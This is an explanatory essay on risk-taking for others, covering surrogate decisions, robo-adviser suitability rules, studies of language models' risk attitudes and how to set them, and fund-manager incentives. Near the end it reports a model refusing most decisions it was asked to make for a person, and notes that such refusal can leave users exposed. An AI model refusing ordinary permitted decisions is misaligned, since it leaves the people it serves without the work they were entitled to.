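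*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found that, on average, people took almost the same risk for others as for themselves, with a difference of 0.009 standard deviations. But the difference depended on the type of decision. People took less risk for others in medical decisions, by 0.27 standard deviations, and more in decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, by 0.55. If the choices follow bell curves, a random choice for another person is riskier than a random choice for oneself a little over 40% of the time in medical decisions and about 65% of the time in decisions about relationships.

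These results are limited because the medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical and nearly all the financial ones involved small sums. Every study of relationships used or adapted the same set of scenarios, so the largest effect might be partly due to those scenarios.

Most participants were also students or members of the public. Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, including financial advisers and hospital leaders. Participants chose between a safe and a risky option in situations such as pension investment or layoffs, either for themselves or for a hypothetical other person. Choices for oneself and for the other person did not differ consistently. In every experiment, though, people took more risk when the outcomes were described as losses than when they were described as gains.

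Individuals don't seem to be consistently bolder or more careful when choosing for others either. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, participants made three kinds of decisions with their own money and with another person's. Only 3% took more risk with the other person's money in all three, or less in all three.

### Weaker feelings and fear of blame

One explanation is that people feel less when the money or the danger is someone else's. If fear makes people cautious about gains and the pain of losing makes them gamble to avoid losses, then someone who feels both less strongly should be closer to risk neutral about gains and losses alike. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in choices for strangers. For friends, people were as cautious about gains as they were for themselves. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision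 Making* similarly reports that cautious participants took more risk for a stranger and bold participants took less, but both groups chose for a friend as they did for themselves.

Weaker feelings might also reduce loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Samuelson's colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If he gives each dollar lost 2.5 times the weight of a dollar won, the bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25 to him. A friend who gives the colleague's losses only 1.5 times the weight of his gains would value the bet at +25 and accept it for him.

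The evidence is mixed on whether people are less loss averse when choosing for others. Eight studies in *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (2012) found that they are, as did *Economic Decisions for Others* (Mengarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2014), which had 34 participants. But *Choosing for others changes dissociable computational mechanisms underpinning risky decision-making* (Fareri, Stasiak and Sokol-Hessner, 2022) found more loss aversion when choices involved somebody else. Mayiwar asked participants about their emotions and how carefully they had thought, and found no difference between choices for themselves and for others.

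Fear of blame would make people more cautious about gains when they choose for others, because someone who rejects a sure gain gets more blame for losing the gamble than credit for winning it. *Self-other differences in decision making under risk* (2018) found that people were more cautious about gains for others than for themselves. The difference disappeared when both options were uncertain, which fits the blame explanation because there was no longer a safe option to reject. Weaker feelings when choosing for others would instead make people bolder about gains, and experimenters have found both results.

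Blame should matter most when the chooser and the other person have a continuing relationship. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a meta-analysis that found extra caution of 0.33 standard deviations in reciprocal relationships and 0.11 outside them. The abstract describes this difference as marginally significant, but a p-value of 0.155 is weak evidence of any difference. Batteux and colleagues' medical results don't show one either, since the extra caution was similar for strangers (0.32) and people close to the chooser (0.26).

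### What this behaviour can justify

Thoma notes in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that people choosing for others don't reliably defer to those people's risk attitudes, choose cautiously, or apply their own attitudes. If any of these is a duty, people often fail to fulfill it. Only the permissive view, which lets choosers use any reasonable risk attitude, avoids that conclusion.

This gives the permissive answer very little support. People often fail to do what they believe they should, and the older adults who let their own preferences affect choices for their partners still thought they ought to follow their partners' wishes. The evidence is more useful against arguments from common practice. Someone who thinks caution for others is normal has to explain why people take more risks with their friends' relationships.

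Learning why people choose as they do for others can also weaken the justification for their choices. If doctors are cautious because they fear lawsuits, their caution is no evidence that caution is good for patients. It is harder to know what to conclude when people choose differently for others because their feelings are weaker. If Samuelson's colleague would regard his own loss aversion as a mistake, a detached friend chooses better for him than he would. But if losing $100 would hurt him as much as he expects, the friend has ignored something that matters to him. We can't tell which is true from records of people's choices.

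The findings matter most for implementing a standard that has already been chosen. A developer could not make an AI agent defer to its users by training it on the choices people make for one another. The agent would probably learn to be cautious about medicine and bold about relationships, and to choose differently when a gain was redescribed as an avoided loss. Training it on accurate predictions of what each person would choose would be closer to substituted judgment.

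Even perfect predictions of what a patient would choose would not show whether she wants others to take the same risks on her behalf. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. The directive could also describe a choice like the one between Thoma's two treatments, so that the patient could state which she would take and whether her surrogate must do the same.

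## Risk questionnaires and suitability rules in automated investment advice

An investor, unlike a patient in a coma, can say how much risk she will accept. Since shortly after the 2008 financial crisis, some investment firms have used software called robo-advisers to turn clients' answers about risk directly into decisions. Robo-advisers choose and manage investments online, often without any human contact. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) puts the money managed by robo-advisers in the United States alone at over $600 billion. They are probably the longest-running case of software that takes risks for large numbers of people based on each person's stated attitude to risk.

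### From answers to a portfolio

A new client fills in a questionnaire on topics such as her age, her goals and how she would react to losses. First Horizon's *What Kind of Digital Investor Are You* cites a study in which these questionnaires had 4 to 27 questions. The software turns her answers into a score and uses it to assign her to a risk class with its own portfolio. Wealthfront, for example, uses scores from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5, giving 20 classes.

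According to a review of more than 200 robo-advisers that Capponi and colleagues cite, most firms choose portfolios by mean-variance analysis. In its simplest form, the client puts a share w of her money in stocks and keeps the rest in cash. If m is the average return of stocks above cash, s² is the variance of that return and γ is her risk aversion, the portfolio is worth this much to her:

Value = w·m − ½γ·w²·s²

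The best share is the one at which a little more stock would add as much to the average return as it costs in risk:

w = m / (γ·s²)

In one of their examples, Capponi and colleagues assume that stocks return 10% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and that cash earns nothing. The formula then gives 0.10/(γ × 0.04), or 2.5/γ. Suppose Maya's risk aversion is 4 and Leo's is 10.

| | Maya | Leo |
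|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 62.5% | 25% |
| Average return | 6.25% | 2.5% |
| Standard deviation | 12.5% | 5% |
| Return in a year two standard deviations below average | −18.75% | −7.5% |
| Sure return that would be just as good | 3.1% | 1.25% |

The software then has to keep the portfolio close to the chosen share of stocks. If stocks rise by 20%, Maya's share grows from 62.5% to about 67%. A robo-adviser will usually sell some stocks once the share has drifted far enough from its target.

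We can also use the formula to calculate how much a client loses by being put in the wrong class. If she gets k times her ideal share of stocks, she keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − k)² of the benefit of investing. She loses only 4% of the benefit if her share is 20% too high or too low, so classes can be fairly coarse without doing much harm. If her share is twice her ideal, she loses all of it. With Maya's portfolio, Leo would be worse off by his own standards than if he had left everything in cash.

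Underestimating a client's γ does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. If the questionnaire makes Leo seem half as risk averse as he is, he gets twice his ideal share and loses the whole benefit. If it makes him seem twice as risk averse, he gets half his ideal share and loses a quarter of the benefit. Since questionnaires are inaccurate, a firm that only wants to follow its clients' attitudes has a reason to round towards caution.

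The portfolio depends on the firm's market forecast as well as the client's risk attitude. A firm that expected stocks to return 6% instead of 10% would put 37.5% of Maya's money in them. Two firms that agree exactly about her risk aversion could therefore give her very different advice.

### What the rules require

In the United States, staff at the SEC (2017), the federal securities regulator, confirmed that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered investment advisers. As the National Law Review explains, advisers must act in their clients' best interests and give only advice that suits their clients' financial situation and objectives. The SEC staff therefore suggested that firms consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information to give such advice. In 2020 the SEC also began requiring brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when recommending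 investments. The *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016) from FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, sets out good practice without adding legal requirements. It recommends, among other things, assessing both how much risk customers can afford and how much they are willing to take, and dealing with contradictory answers.

The European Union's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires advisers and portfolio managers to assess suitability. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains how it expects firms to do this in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Under these guidelines, firms should ask a client what loss she would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk, and they can use graphs or concrete figures. If Leo said he could accept losing 7.5% in a very bad year, the firm could work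 backwards through the table to a 25% share in stocks. However, like Holt and Laury's participants, he might be more cautious with real money at stake.

The United Kingdom based its suitability rules on the same directive before it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's Handbook website hosts ESMA's earlier guidelines, which describe a strengthened requirement to consider clients' risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. ESMA has since replaced those guidelines for the EU. In 2023 the regulator added a Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

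Under all these rules, the firm remains responsible for the advice. ESMA tells firms not to give the impression that the client decides which investments suit her, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. This is stricter than the menu of AI agents that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, where users who make an informed choice of setting bear some responsibility for it. A client of a European adviser may adapt her stated sustainability preferences to get a particular product, but she can't waive her risk profile. If the product is too risky for that profile, the firm must not recommend it.

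### When capacity overrides willingness

Risk tolerance is an attitude, the willingness to take risk, whereas risk capacity is how much someone can lose and still meet her commitments. ESMA treats risk tolerance as one of a client's objectives and the ability to bear losses as part of her financial situation, and an investment has to suit both.

Suppose Maya has £100,000 and must pay £90,000 for a flat next year. Based on her risk attitude alone, she would hold 62.5% in stocks, but a year two standard deviations below average would leave her with £81,250. To limit her loss in such a year to £10,000, she can hold at most about 33% in stocks. An adviser should use 33%, the lower of the two figures. If Leo had £10 million and no commitments, he could bear the losses from holding far more than 25% in stocks, but the adviser would still have to respect his caution.

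One reason to put capacity first is that it often concerns facts that clients overlook. ESMA wants firms to ask clients about income, debts and other commitments rather than whether they have enough money to invest. Correcting a client's view of her finances does not override her attitude to risk. It is like correcting a patient's view of the odds, which Buchak accepts.

This justification doesn't cover a client who understands exactly what she could lose and wants to go ahead. Stopping her looks paternalistic, unless her family or creditors would share the loss. But the suitability rules limit only what an adviser may do for her, and she can still open an ordinary trading account and buy the stocks herself. The rules therefore fit Thoma's point that a person may have one risk attitude when choosing for herself, while a different one may be owed when one person chooses for another.

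Another reason for a separate capacity test is that the formula can't represent the point at which Maya loses the flat, because a fixed γ makes each further loss worse for her at a steady rate. If she had thought about the flat when she answered the questionnaire, she would probably have answered much more cautiously. To that extent, the capacity test corrects a poor measure of what she wants.

Joint accounts raise the problem of choosing one risk attitude for several people. ESMA says that if joint clients can't agree on their objectives, the firm should use the more conservative objectives or decline to serve them. It also warns that averaging clients' knowledge and competence would probably breach the duty to act in their best interests. If Maya and Leo invest together with 25% in stocks, the more conservative choice, Leo gets his ideal portfolio and Maya keeps 64% of her possible benefit.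 If the firm averaged their ideal stock allocations, Maya would keep 91% of her possible benefit, but Leo would keep only 44% of his.

The conservative rule protects Leo from a risk he rejected, at Maya's expense. It is more cautious than Buchak's default, which applies only when a person's risk attitude is unknown. This firm may know both Leo's and Maya's attitudes well. If the money is easy to divide, separate accounts would serve them both better.

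### Whether advice follows the answers

Human advisers have long had to ask about risk tolerance, but the answers seem to have had little effect on what they recommend. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied the portfolios of Canadian households. According to Alpha Architect (2017), their data covered more than 5,900 advisers and about 581,000 clients between 1999 and 2012. The identity of a client's adviser accounted for considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial sophistication did. An adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted what his clients held.

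These advisers were in effect giving clients their own risk attitudes, or at least their own beliefs about the market. In a 2014 version of the study, Foerster and colleagues also found that advisers led clients to take more risk, and that the average client paid over 2.7% a year in fees. On average, these fees cancelled out clients' gains from the extra risk. In the earlier example, a fee of that size would reduce the value of investing from 3.1% to about 0.4% for Maya, and would leave Leo worse off than if he held cash. Many clients would benefit more from lower fees than from a more accurate risk score.

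Software removes the influence of an individual adviser's taste, since everyone with the same score gets the same portfolio. The firm still decides which portfolio goes with which score, and a mistake in that matching affects every client in the class at once. ESMA therefore expects firms to document and test their algorithms and, if necessary, to suspend advice when they find an error. It also says that tools which classify clients broadly are not fit for purpose. Firms may still use common portfolios for clients with the same profile if they check that each portfolio suits each client. The calculation above suggests that putting clients in the wrong class is a greater danger than using wide classes.

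In the best-known study of robo-advice results, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi followed investors before and after they adopted a robo-adviser that built portfolios around their holdings and preferences. Poorly diversified investors bought more stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Investors who were already well diversified traded more, and their portfolios became somewhat less volatile. D'Acunto and colleagues report in the working paper that this extra trading had no effect on average performance for investors who had held more than ten stocks.

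All groups also became less prone to some common mistakes, such as chasing recent trends and selling winning stocks while keeping losing ones. But the investors chose to adopt the service, and they were more active and had more money than those who didn't. The clearest gains came from diversification, which cautious and bold investors would both want because it reduces risk without requiring a lower average return. The study is good evidence that the software helped some people invest better, but much weaker evidence that it gave each of them the right amount of risk.

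Robo-advice is evidence that limited deference to clients' risk attitudes is feasible on a large scale. A firm can use each client's answers to choose one of a few portfolios, exclude any whose losses she couldn't afford, and remain responsible for the result.

### Updating without passing on panic

A client's risk attitude can change after she fills in the questionnaire. Capponi and colleagues model a robo-adviser that contacts its client at regular intervals and adjusts the portfolio in between. In their model, her true risk aversion depends on her age, the state of the economy and personal events that the software can't observe. When it asks, however, she overreacts to recent market returns:

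Reported γ = true γ × e^(−β × d)

Here d is the average monthly return since the last contact, minus the return she should have expected, and β measures how strongly she overreacts. Suppose Maya's β is 4 and last month's return was 15 percentage points below what she should have expected. If the software last contacted her a month ago, d is −0.15, so she reports a γ of about 7.3 instead of 4, and her share in stocks falls from 62.5% to 34%. If it last contacted her three months ago and the other two months' returns were as expected, d is −0.05, so she reports about 4.9 and keeps 51% in stocks.

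Asking less often therefore reduces the effect of panic, but the software then takes longer to detect real changes, such as a new job. The table shows the software's average error in estimating the client's risk tolerance. It applies the researchers' approximate formula to their illustrative figures, which include a 5% chance each month that a personal event changes her risk aversion.

| Months between contacts | No overreaction | β = 2 | β = 4 |
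|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 12 | 14% | 16% | 18% |

For a client with a β of 4, the best interval is about four months. Asking her every month is as bad as asking once a year. Some firms already discourage frequent changes. Wealthfront allowed clients one change of risk score a month and suggested that anyone who tried more than three in a year find another manager. ESMA also recommends checking for profiles that change too often, but its concern is that a firm might persuade a client to change her answers so that a product appears suitable.

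The model treats a client's reaction to recent returns as a bias and her extra caution in a recession as part of her true attitude. Capponi and colleagues still question whether the software should act on this caution, because stocks tend to offer better average returns for their risk in recessions. They simulated ten years of investing for a client with 60% in stocks in normal times. Cutting this to 42% in recessions gave an average total return of 74%, compared with 88% for keeping it at 60%. The chance of a loss greater than about 12% was 1 in 100 in both cases. They suggest showing clients figures like these and encouraging them to keep the same share in stocks throughout.

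Giving a client this information respects her attitude better than ignoring her instructions would. But the simulation covers only her investments. In a recession she may also lose her job and have to sell stocks at a low price to pay her rent, which would reduce her capacity for loss even if her willingness stayed the same. Advice to hold on is sound for someone with secure income and savings but could harm someone without them.

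ESMA's definition of robo-advice covers any automated or semi-automated system that clients use directly, so it would include a language model that an investment firm offered for advice. Such a model could ask a client why she wanted to change her portfolio, and treat a lost job differently from a bad week in the market. But she could also talk to it every day, and if it adjusted her portfolio after each conversation, her panic would affect her investments more than if it relied on a questionnaire she filled in three times a year.

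## What risk attitudes language models have and whether a user's can be passed on

A robo-adviser's attitude to risk is a number in a formula, which its developer can read and change. A language model has no such number, so researchers have to infer its attitude from how it chooses between safe and risky options when its user hasn't said how cautious to be.

### Choices between gambles

Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and a sure 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times. In this test, a risk-neutral model that refuses a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

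The newer models may just be calculating averages and acting on the answer. Most of the older models also calculated averages correctly, but they more often chose differently because of the details of the situation. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the written explanations. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher average, 35% of its explanations made no use of the scenario, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it decided.

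Even GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious as the stakes rose. It was risk neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but when they were worth $10 million, it gave up about 8% of the average to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% at the lower stakes and 24% at the higher. Someone who tested an agent with small sums would therefore misjudge how cautiously it would handle her life savings.

In thirteen more realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of them. The main exception among the other models was a choice of fund for teachers' pensions, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became strongly risk averse. In one answer about the pensions, Claude argued that the teachers could not easily absorb a loss late in life and had not consented to the gamble.

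Mikaelson and colleagues also told models to choose for a person by estimating what that person would prefer. Five of the nine models then became more cautious than they were when choosing for themselves:

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | Certainty equivalent for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
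| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no reliable difference between choosing for themselves and choosing for a person. They chose as though the person were risk neutral, which most people are not. Llama 4 Maverick also chose about neutrally for the person, although it had been risk seeking for itself. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were probably closer to the average person's risk attitude, but they had no information about the particular person.

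Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how strongly models prefer one option to another. They showed each model two investment portfolios and required it to answer with a single letter, A or B. A language model calculates a score for each letter before producing one, and the difference between the scores determines the odds of A against B. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly in models whose weights are public, and estimated the odds for most of the others by asking repeatedly. They then found the β that best explained the results if each model values a portfolio at:

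Value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the portfolio's average return and σ its standard deviation, both in per cent. A β of zero means risk neutrality, and a higher β means more risk aversion.

All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.0031 and 0.0114. Suppose portfolio A returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 35%. The least risk-averse model would value A at 5.6 and B at 5.9, so it would choose B. The most risk-averse model would value A at 4.4 and B at −5.1, so it would choose A.

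These results seem to conflict with the near neutrality that Mikaelson and colleagues found. Buchanan and Foster tested mostly older or smaller models and gave them no chance to reason. But their questions stated the average returns, so a failure to calculate them can't explain the models' caution. Questions about investment may themselves make models cautious, as in the pension scenario, perhaps because models have learned from so much advice to invest prudently.

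Buchanan and Foster also found that irrelevant features affected the models' answers. When the two portfolios were identical, Gemma 4 almost always favoured the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. The researchers corrected for labels by asking each question again with the options swapped. An ordinary user wouldn't do this, so the order of the options could decide a close choice.

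### Simulated tasks and the comparison with people

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared 100 people with six models on tasks closer to real work. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. The people and models all steered a simulated drone through wind they couldn't observe directly, decided how urgently a simulated patient needed care, and divided money among investments of low, medium and high volatility.

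Someone who acts boldly may accept the danger or fail to notice it. To distinguish the two, the researchers asked people and models to rate the danger from 0 to 100, then compared how boldly each acted at the same rating. This comparison works less well in the drone task, because the researchers asked for the rating after the flight. A pilot whose bold flight went badly might have rated the wind as more dangerous than they would have beforehand.

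At similar danger ratings, most models acted in much the same way each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice in 99.7% of trials, and Grok 4 did so in 80.3%. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks, which involved a drone, patients and money. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two. An exception like this is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to predict a model's behaviour from tests in another field.

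Sun and colleagues report that the people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered in a narrow band near the human average. They suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's differences, but they had no access to the models' training and couldn't test this.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If the scores of six models and 100 people came from the same bell curve, the people's scores would still cover about twice as wide a range on average, because there are more people. Random error in people's scores could widen their range further. The finding is plausible, since a few companies train most of the widely used models in similar ways, but six models are too few to show how much narrower the models' true range is.

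### When one model serves millions of people

Even if models differed as much as people, a single popular model would still apply one default attitude to all its users. If that attitude is close to the average, about half of them will get more risk than they want and half will get less. This resembles Scharding's proposal to use the population's average risk preference, except that nobody has measured the average or agreed to use it. If other companies' models have similar attitudes, an unhappy user can't get a better match by switching. The menu of agents that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe would then exist only if developers deliberately gave the agents different risk attitudes.

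Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that, despite a fourfold difference in risk aversion between models, even the most risk-averse one may not be cautious enough for some users. With the stocks and cash from the earlier robo-advice example, the formula would put about 88% of a client's money in stocks using that model's β of 0.0114, and all of it using any of the other eleven models' values. Maya wanted 62.5% in stocks and Leo wanted 25%. The models' figures extrapolate from forced choices between two portfolios, so a model might behave differently as a real adviser. But they show that a model can count as risk averse and still take far more risk than its user wants.

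People also gain less from sharing risk when their agents all have the same risk attitude. Ann and Ben gained £880 in total by dividing a gamble in proportion to their risk tolerances of £10,000 and £30,000. Suppose each now has an agent that assumes the average tolerance, £20,000. The agents would split the gamble equally, and each would report a gain of about £440 for its user. But Ann's half is actually worth −£910 to her, and the total gain falls to £40.

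Buchanan and Foster point out that when many agents trade in one market, their risk attitudes affect how the market allocates resources. Cautious investors usually pass risk to bolder ones, but agents with the same attitude would have less reason to trade. They would also be more likely to sell at the same time, which adds to the danger of correlated errors.

### Telling an agent or showing it

A user could replace the default with her own attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three ways to fit an agent to its user. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy her recorded behaviour. In prompting, she or the developer gives it written instructions. In preference modelling, developers train a model to predict which options she prefers and use its predictions to guide the agent.

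*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with past choices as guides for an AI agent. The analysis covered 267 American adults, who first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, which the researchers used to score the agents. One of the new choices determined each participant's bonus, and an agent's prediction might be used for that choice, so participants had a reason to write useful instructions.

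The agents used Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often they and a standard economic model of risk aversion correctly predicted the new choices.

| Information about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Two hard choices, or two of the kind Allais described | about 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
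| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using the economic model | 75% |

Two well-chosen questions were as useful on average as a person's own description of how she chooses. The easy questions helped less because almost everyone answers them the same way.

Showing an agent all of a person's past choices worked slightly better than giving it written instructions. Out of 13 new choices, an agent with no information got about 8.5 right, one with written instructions got 9.2, and one with the past choices got 9.6. The best method was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of those errors must come from people's own inconsistency, since about half of Holt and Laury's participants changed their answers when they repeated the same list. Ellis and Huang changed every question between the two rounds, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error comes from this inconsistency.

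People seem to have trouble putting their risk attitudes into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from their choices averaged 1,546 and led to better predictions. Describing an attitude was hardest for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory in the ways Allais described. For each such departure, the agent given instructions was 4.1 percentage points less accurate, while the agent given past choices was 2.6 points less accurate.

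Past choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants and worse for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When one method produced a better agent than the other, participants chose the better agent 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing.

A developer could give the agent both a person's instructions and their past choices, but the result would then depend on how the model resolves conflicts between them. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two people who gave the same information to different assistants could therefore get different amounts of risk.

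Ellis and Huang's experiment also counts an agent as correct only if it chooses what the person would choose for herself. Thoma pointed out that a cautious person may want someone acting for her to be bolder than she is. If she instructed an agent to be bolder and it obeyed, its score would fall even though it had done what she asked. So when instructions and choices conflict, a lower score for an agent that follows the instructions is not always a reason to ignore them.

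### Training an attitude into a model

Developers can also change a model's attitude by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its weights with further training. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly someone with the target β would prefer one to the other. They then trained the model to answer A or B with probabilities that matched this preference.

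Their targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045, which is more cautious but still about half the model's original β of 0.009. In the earlier example, a model that met the first target would choose portfolio B, and one that met the second would choose portfolio A. Buchanan and Foster report that the trained model's choices matched both targets with high precision.

This shows that developers can set a numerical attitude when the options are portfolios with a stated average and standard deviation. A user also needs the model to apply that attitude to decisions unlike the training questions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this with two Qwen and two Gemma models. They wrote descriptions of an agent that is averse to risking its own resources, and trained each model to act as though such a description were always in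 its prompt. An agent with the target attitude would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. The training questions were open-ended, and none offered a choice between two options with numerical probabilities.

The trained attitude carried over to such menus. In the Gemma models, it also carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about saving lives or a user's money. Since the descriptions concerned the agent's own resources, weaker transfer to a user's money isn't necessarily a failure. But it means a developer can't assume a model will be as careful with a user's savings as it is with its own budget.

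Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the decision, for example by hiding it inside a longer piece of work, requiring the model to act through a software tool, or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on menus. These were the best results from twelve descriptions, so a typical description would do worse. With the Gemma models, direct training on menus worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

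A company that fine-tuned a separate model for each user would need much more evidence of that user's risk attitude than two choices provide. Fine-tuning seems better suited to producing a few agents with different risk attitudes, each of which the company could test thoroughly.

### Whether broad risk classes still make sense

In 2024 Clatterbuck and colleagues proposed that developers start with a general method for sorting users into risk classes, instead of training a model on each user's preferences. They had concluded that some ways of measuring people's risk attitudes are much more reliable and valid than others.

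Ellis and Huang's results support this as a starting point. Treating everyone alike gave 65% accuracy. Grouping people by the right two binary choices, which creates at most four groups, raised accuracy to about 71%. Using all 13 choices added only another three percentage points. The robo-advice calculation also supported broad classes, because small errors in a portfolio cost the client little.

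The main reason for using classes now, however, is that the evidence about each person is weak, so finer classes would mostly reproduce measurement errors. The models' abilities are less of an obstacle than before. An agent given 13 past choices now predicts about as well as an economic model fitted to the same choices, and Buchanan and Foster could train a model to follow a precise numerical target. Many of the newest models also switch abruptly from always gambling to always taking the sure amount. If such a model's attitude is slightly wrong for its user, it will make the same mistake every time the options fall between her switching point and its own.

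Assigning a person one class for all their decisions would be harder to defend, because people's attitudes differ between areas such as health and money, and models' attitudes change with the subject and the stakes. An agent labelled "cautious" after a test with $10 gambles might be much more cautious with $10 million, or much bolder with a drone. Developers would need to assign a class for each area and check that the agent follows it at the stakes it will face.

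Tests with lotteries can't replace checking how a model behaves as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences don't strongly predict what they do as agents, and they warn that their own lottery results may not either. Sun and colleagues used tasks that involve a series of actions, but the tasks were simulated. Ellis and Huang paid their participants real money, but their agents only chose between lotteries with known odds. None of these studies followed an agent that had an instructed or trained risk attitude while it managed someone's money or travel over several months.

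An agent may also decline to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions, including 69% of those in which it was choosing tokens for a person. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A refusal leaves the user with whatever happens if nobody acts. If her savings are already in a risky fund, that could be the riskiest option available, even though refusing may look cautious.

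## When the losses fall on someone else

An agent that knows its principal's risk attitude exactly may still gamble too much on her behalf if it shares her gains but not her losses. Suppose a fund manager keeps 20% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss. He can make a sure £20 for his client or take an even chance of gaining £100 or losing £120.

| Option | Manager's average | Client's average after the fee |
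|---|---|---|
| Sure £20 | £4 | £16 |
| Gamble | £10 | −£20 |

The manager prefers the gamble, which no risk-neutral or cautious client would accept. Even a cautious manager would prefer it. With square-root utility for his fee, he would value an even chance of £20 or nothing at £5, which is more than a sure £4. Economists call this kind of pay convex because its graph is flat for losses and then bends upwards. If the possible loss grew from £120 to £1,000, the gamble would be worth the same to him.

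### Fund managers who are behind

Managers can face convex incentives even if they charge a fixed percentage of the money they manage. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new investment tends to flow to the funds with the best results in a calendar year. A manager whose fund is far behind in July therefore has little to lose by falling further and a lot to gain by catching up.

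Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility afterwards more than funds that were winning, and this difference grew as investors became more aware of fund performance. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how much new money a fund would attract at each level of return to work out which funds would gain from more risk. Comparing the shares that funds held in September and December, they found that funds had changed their risk in the direction the incentives favoured.

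Later researchers got mixed results, which Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traced to a flaw in the method. Ranking funds by their returns in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by how much risk they took, and unusual levels of risk tend to return to normal without any decision by the manager. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind took more risk.

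The effect varies, though. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that before 2000, poor performers took more risk late in the year, but after that they didn't. It also found that managers shifted risk less when the relationship between performance and investor flows was less convex. Among hedge funds, which usually do take a share of profits, *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* found that volatility in the second half of the year was only 0.2% higher for the worst mid-year performers than for the best, who had also increased their risk. So the incentive seems real, but its effect on professional managers is often small.

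One theoretical reason is that no pay schedule makes every expected utility maximiser more willing to take risks, as the economist Stephen Ross proved in 2004. Jennifer Carpenter showed in 2000 that a risk-averse manager whose pay includes options on the fund sometimes takes less risk than he would with his own money, and that giving him more options makes him more cautious.

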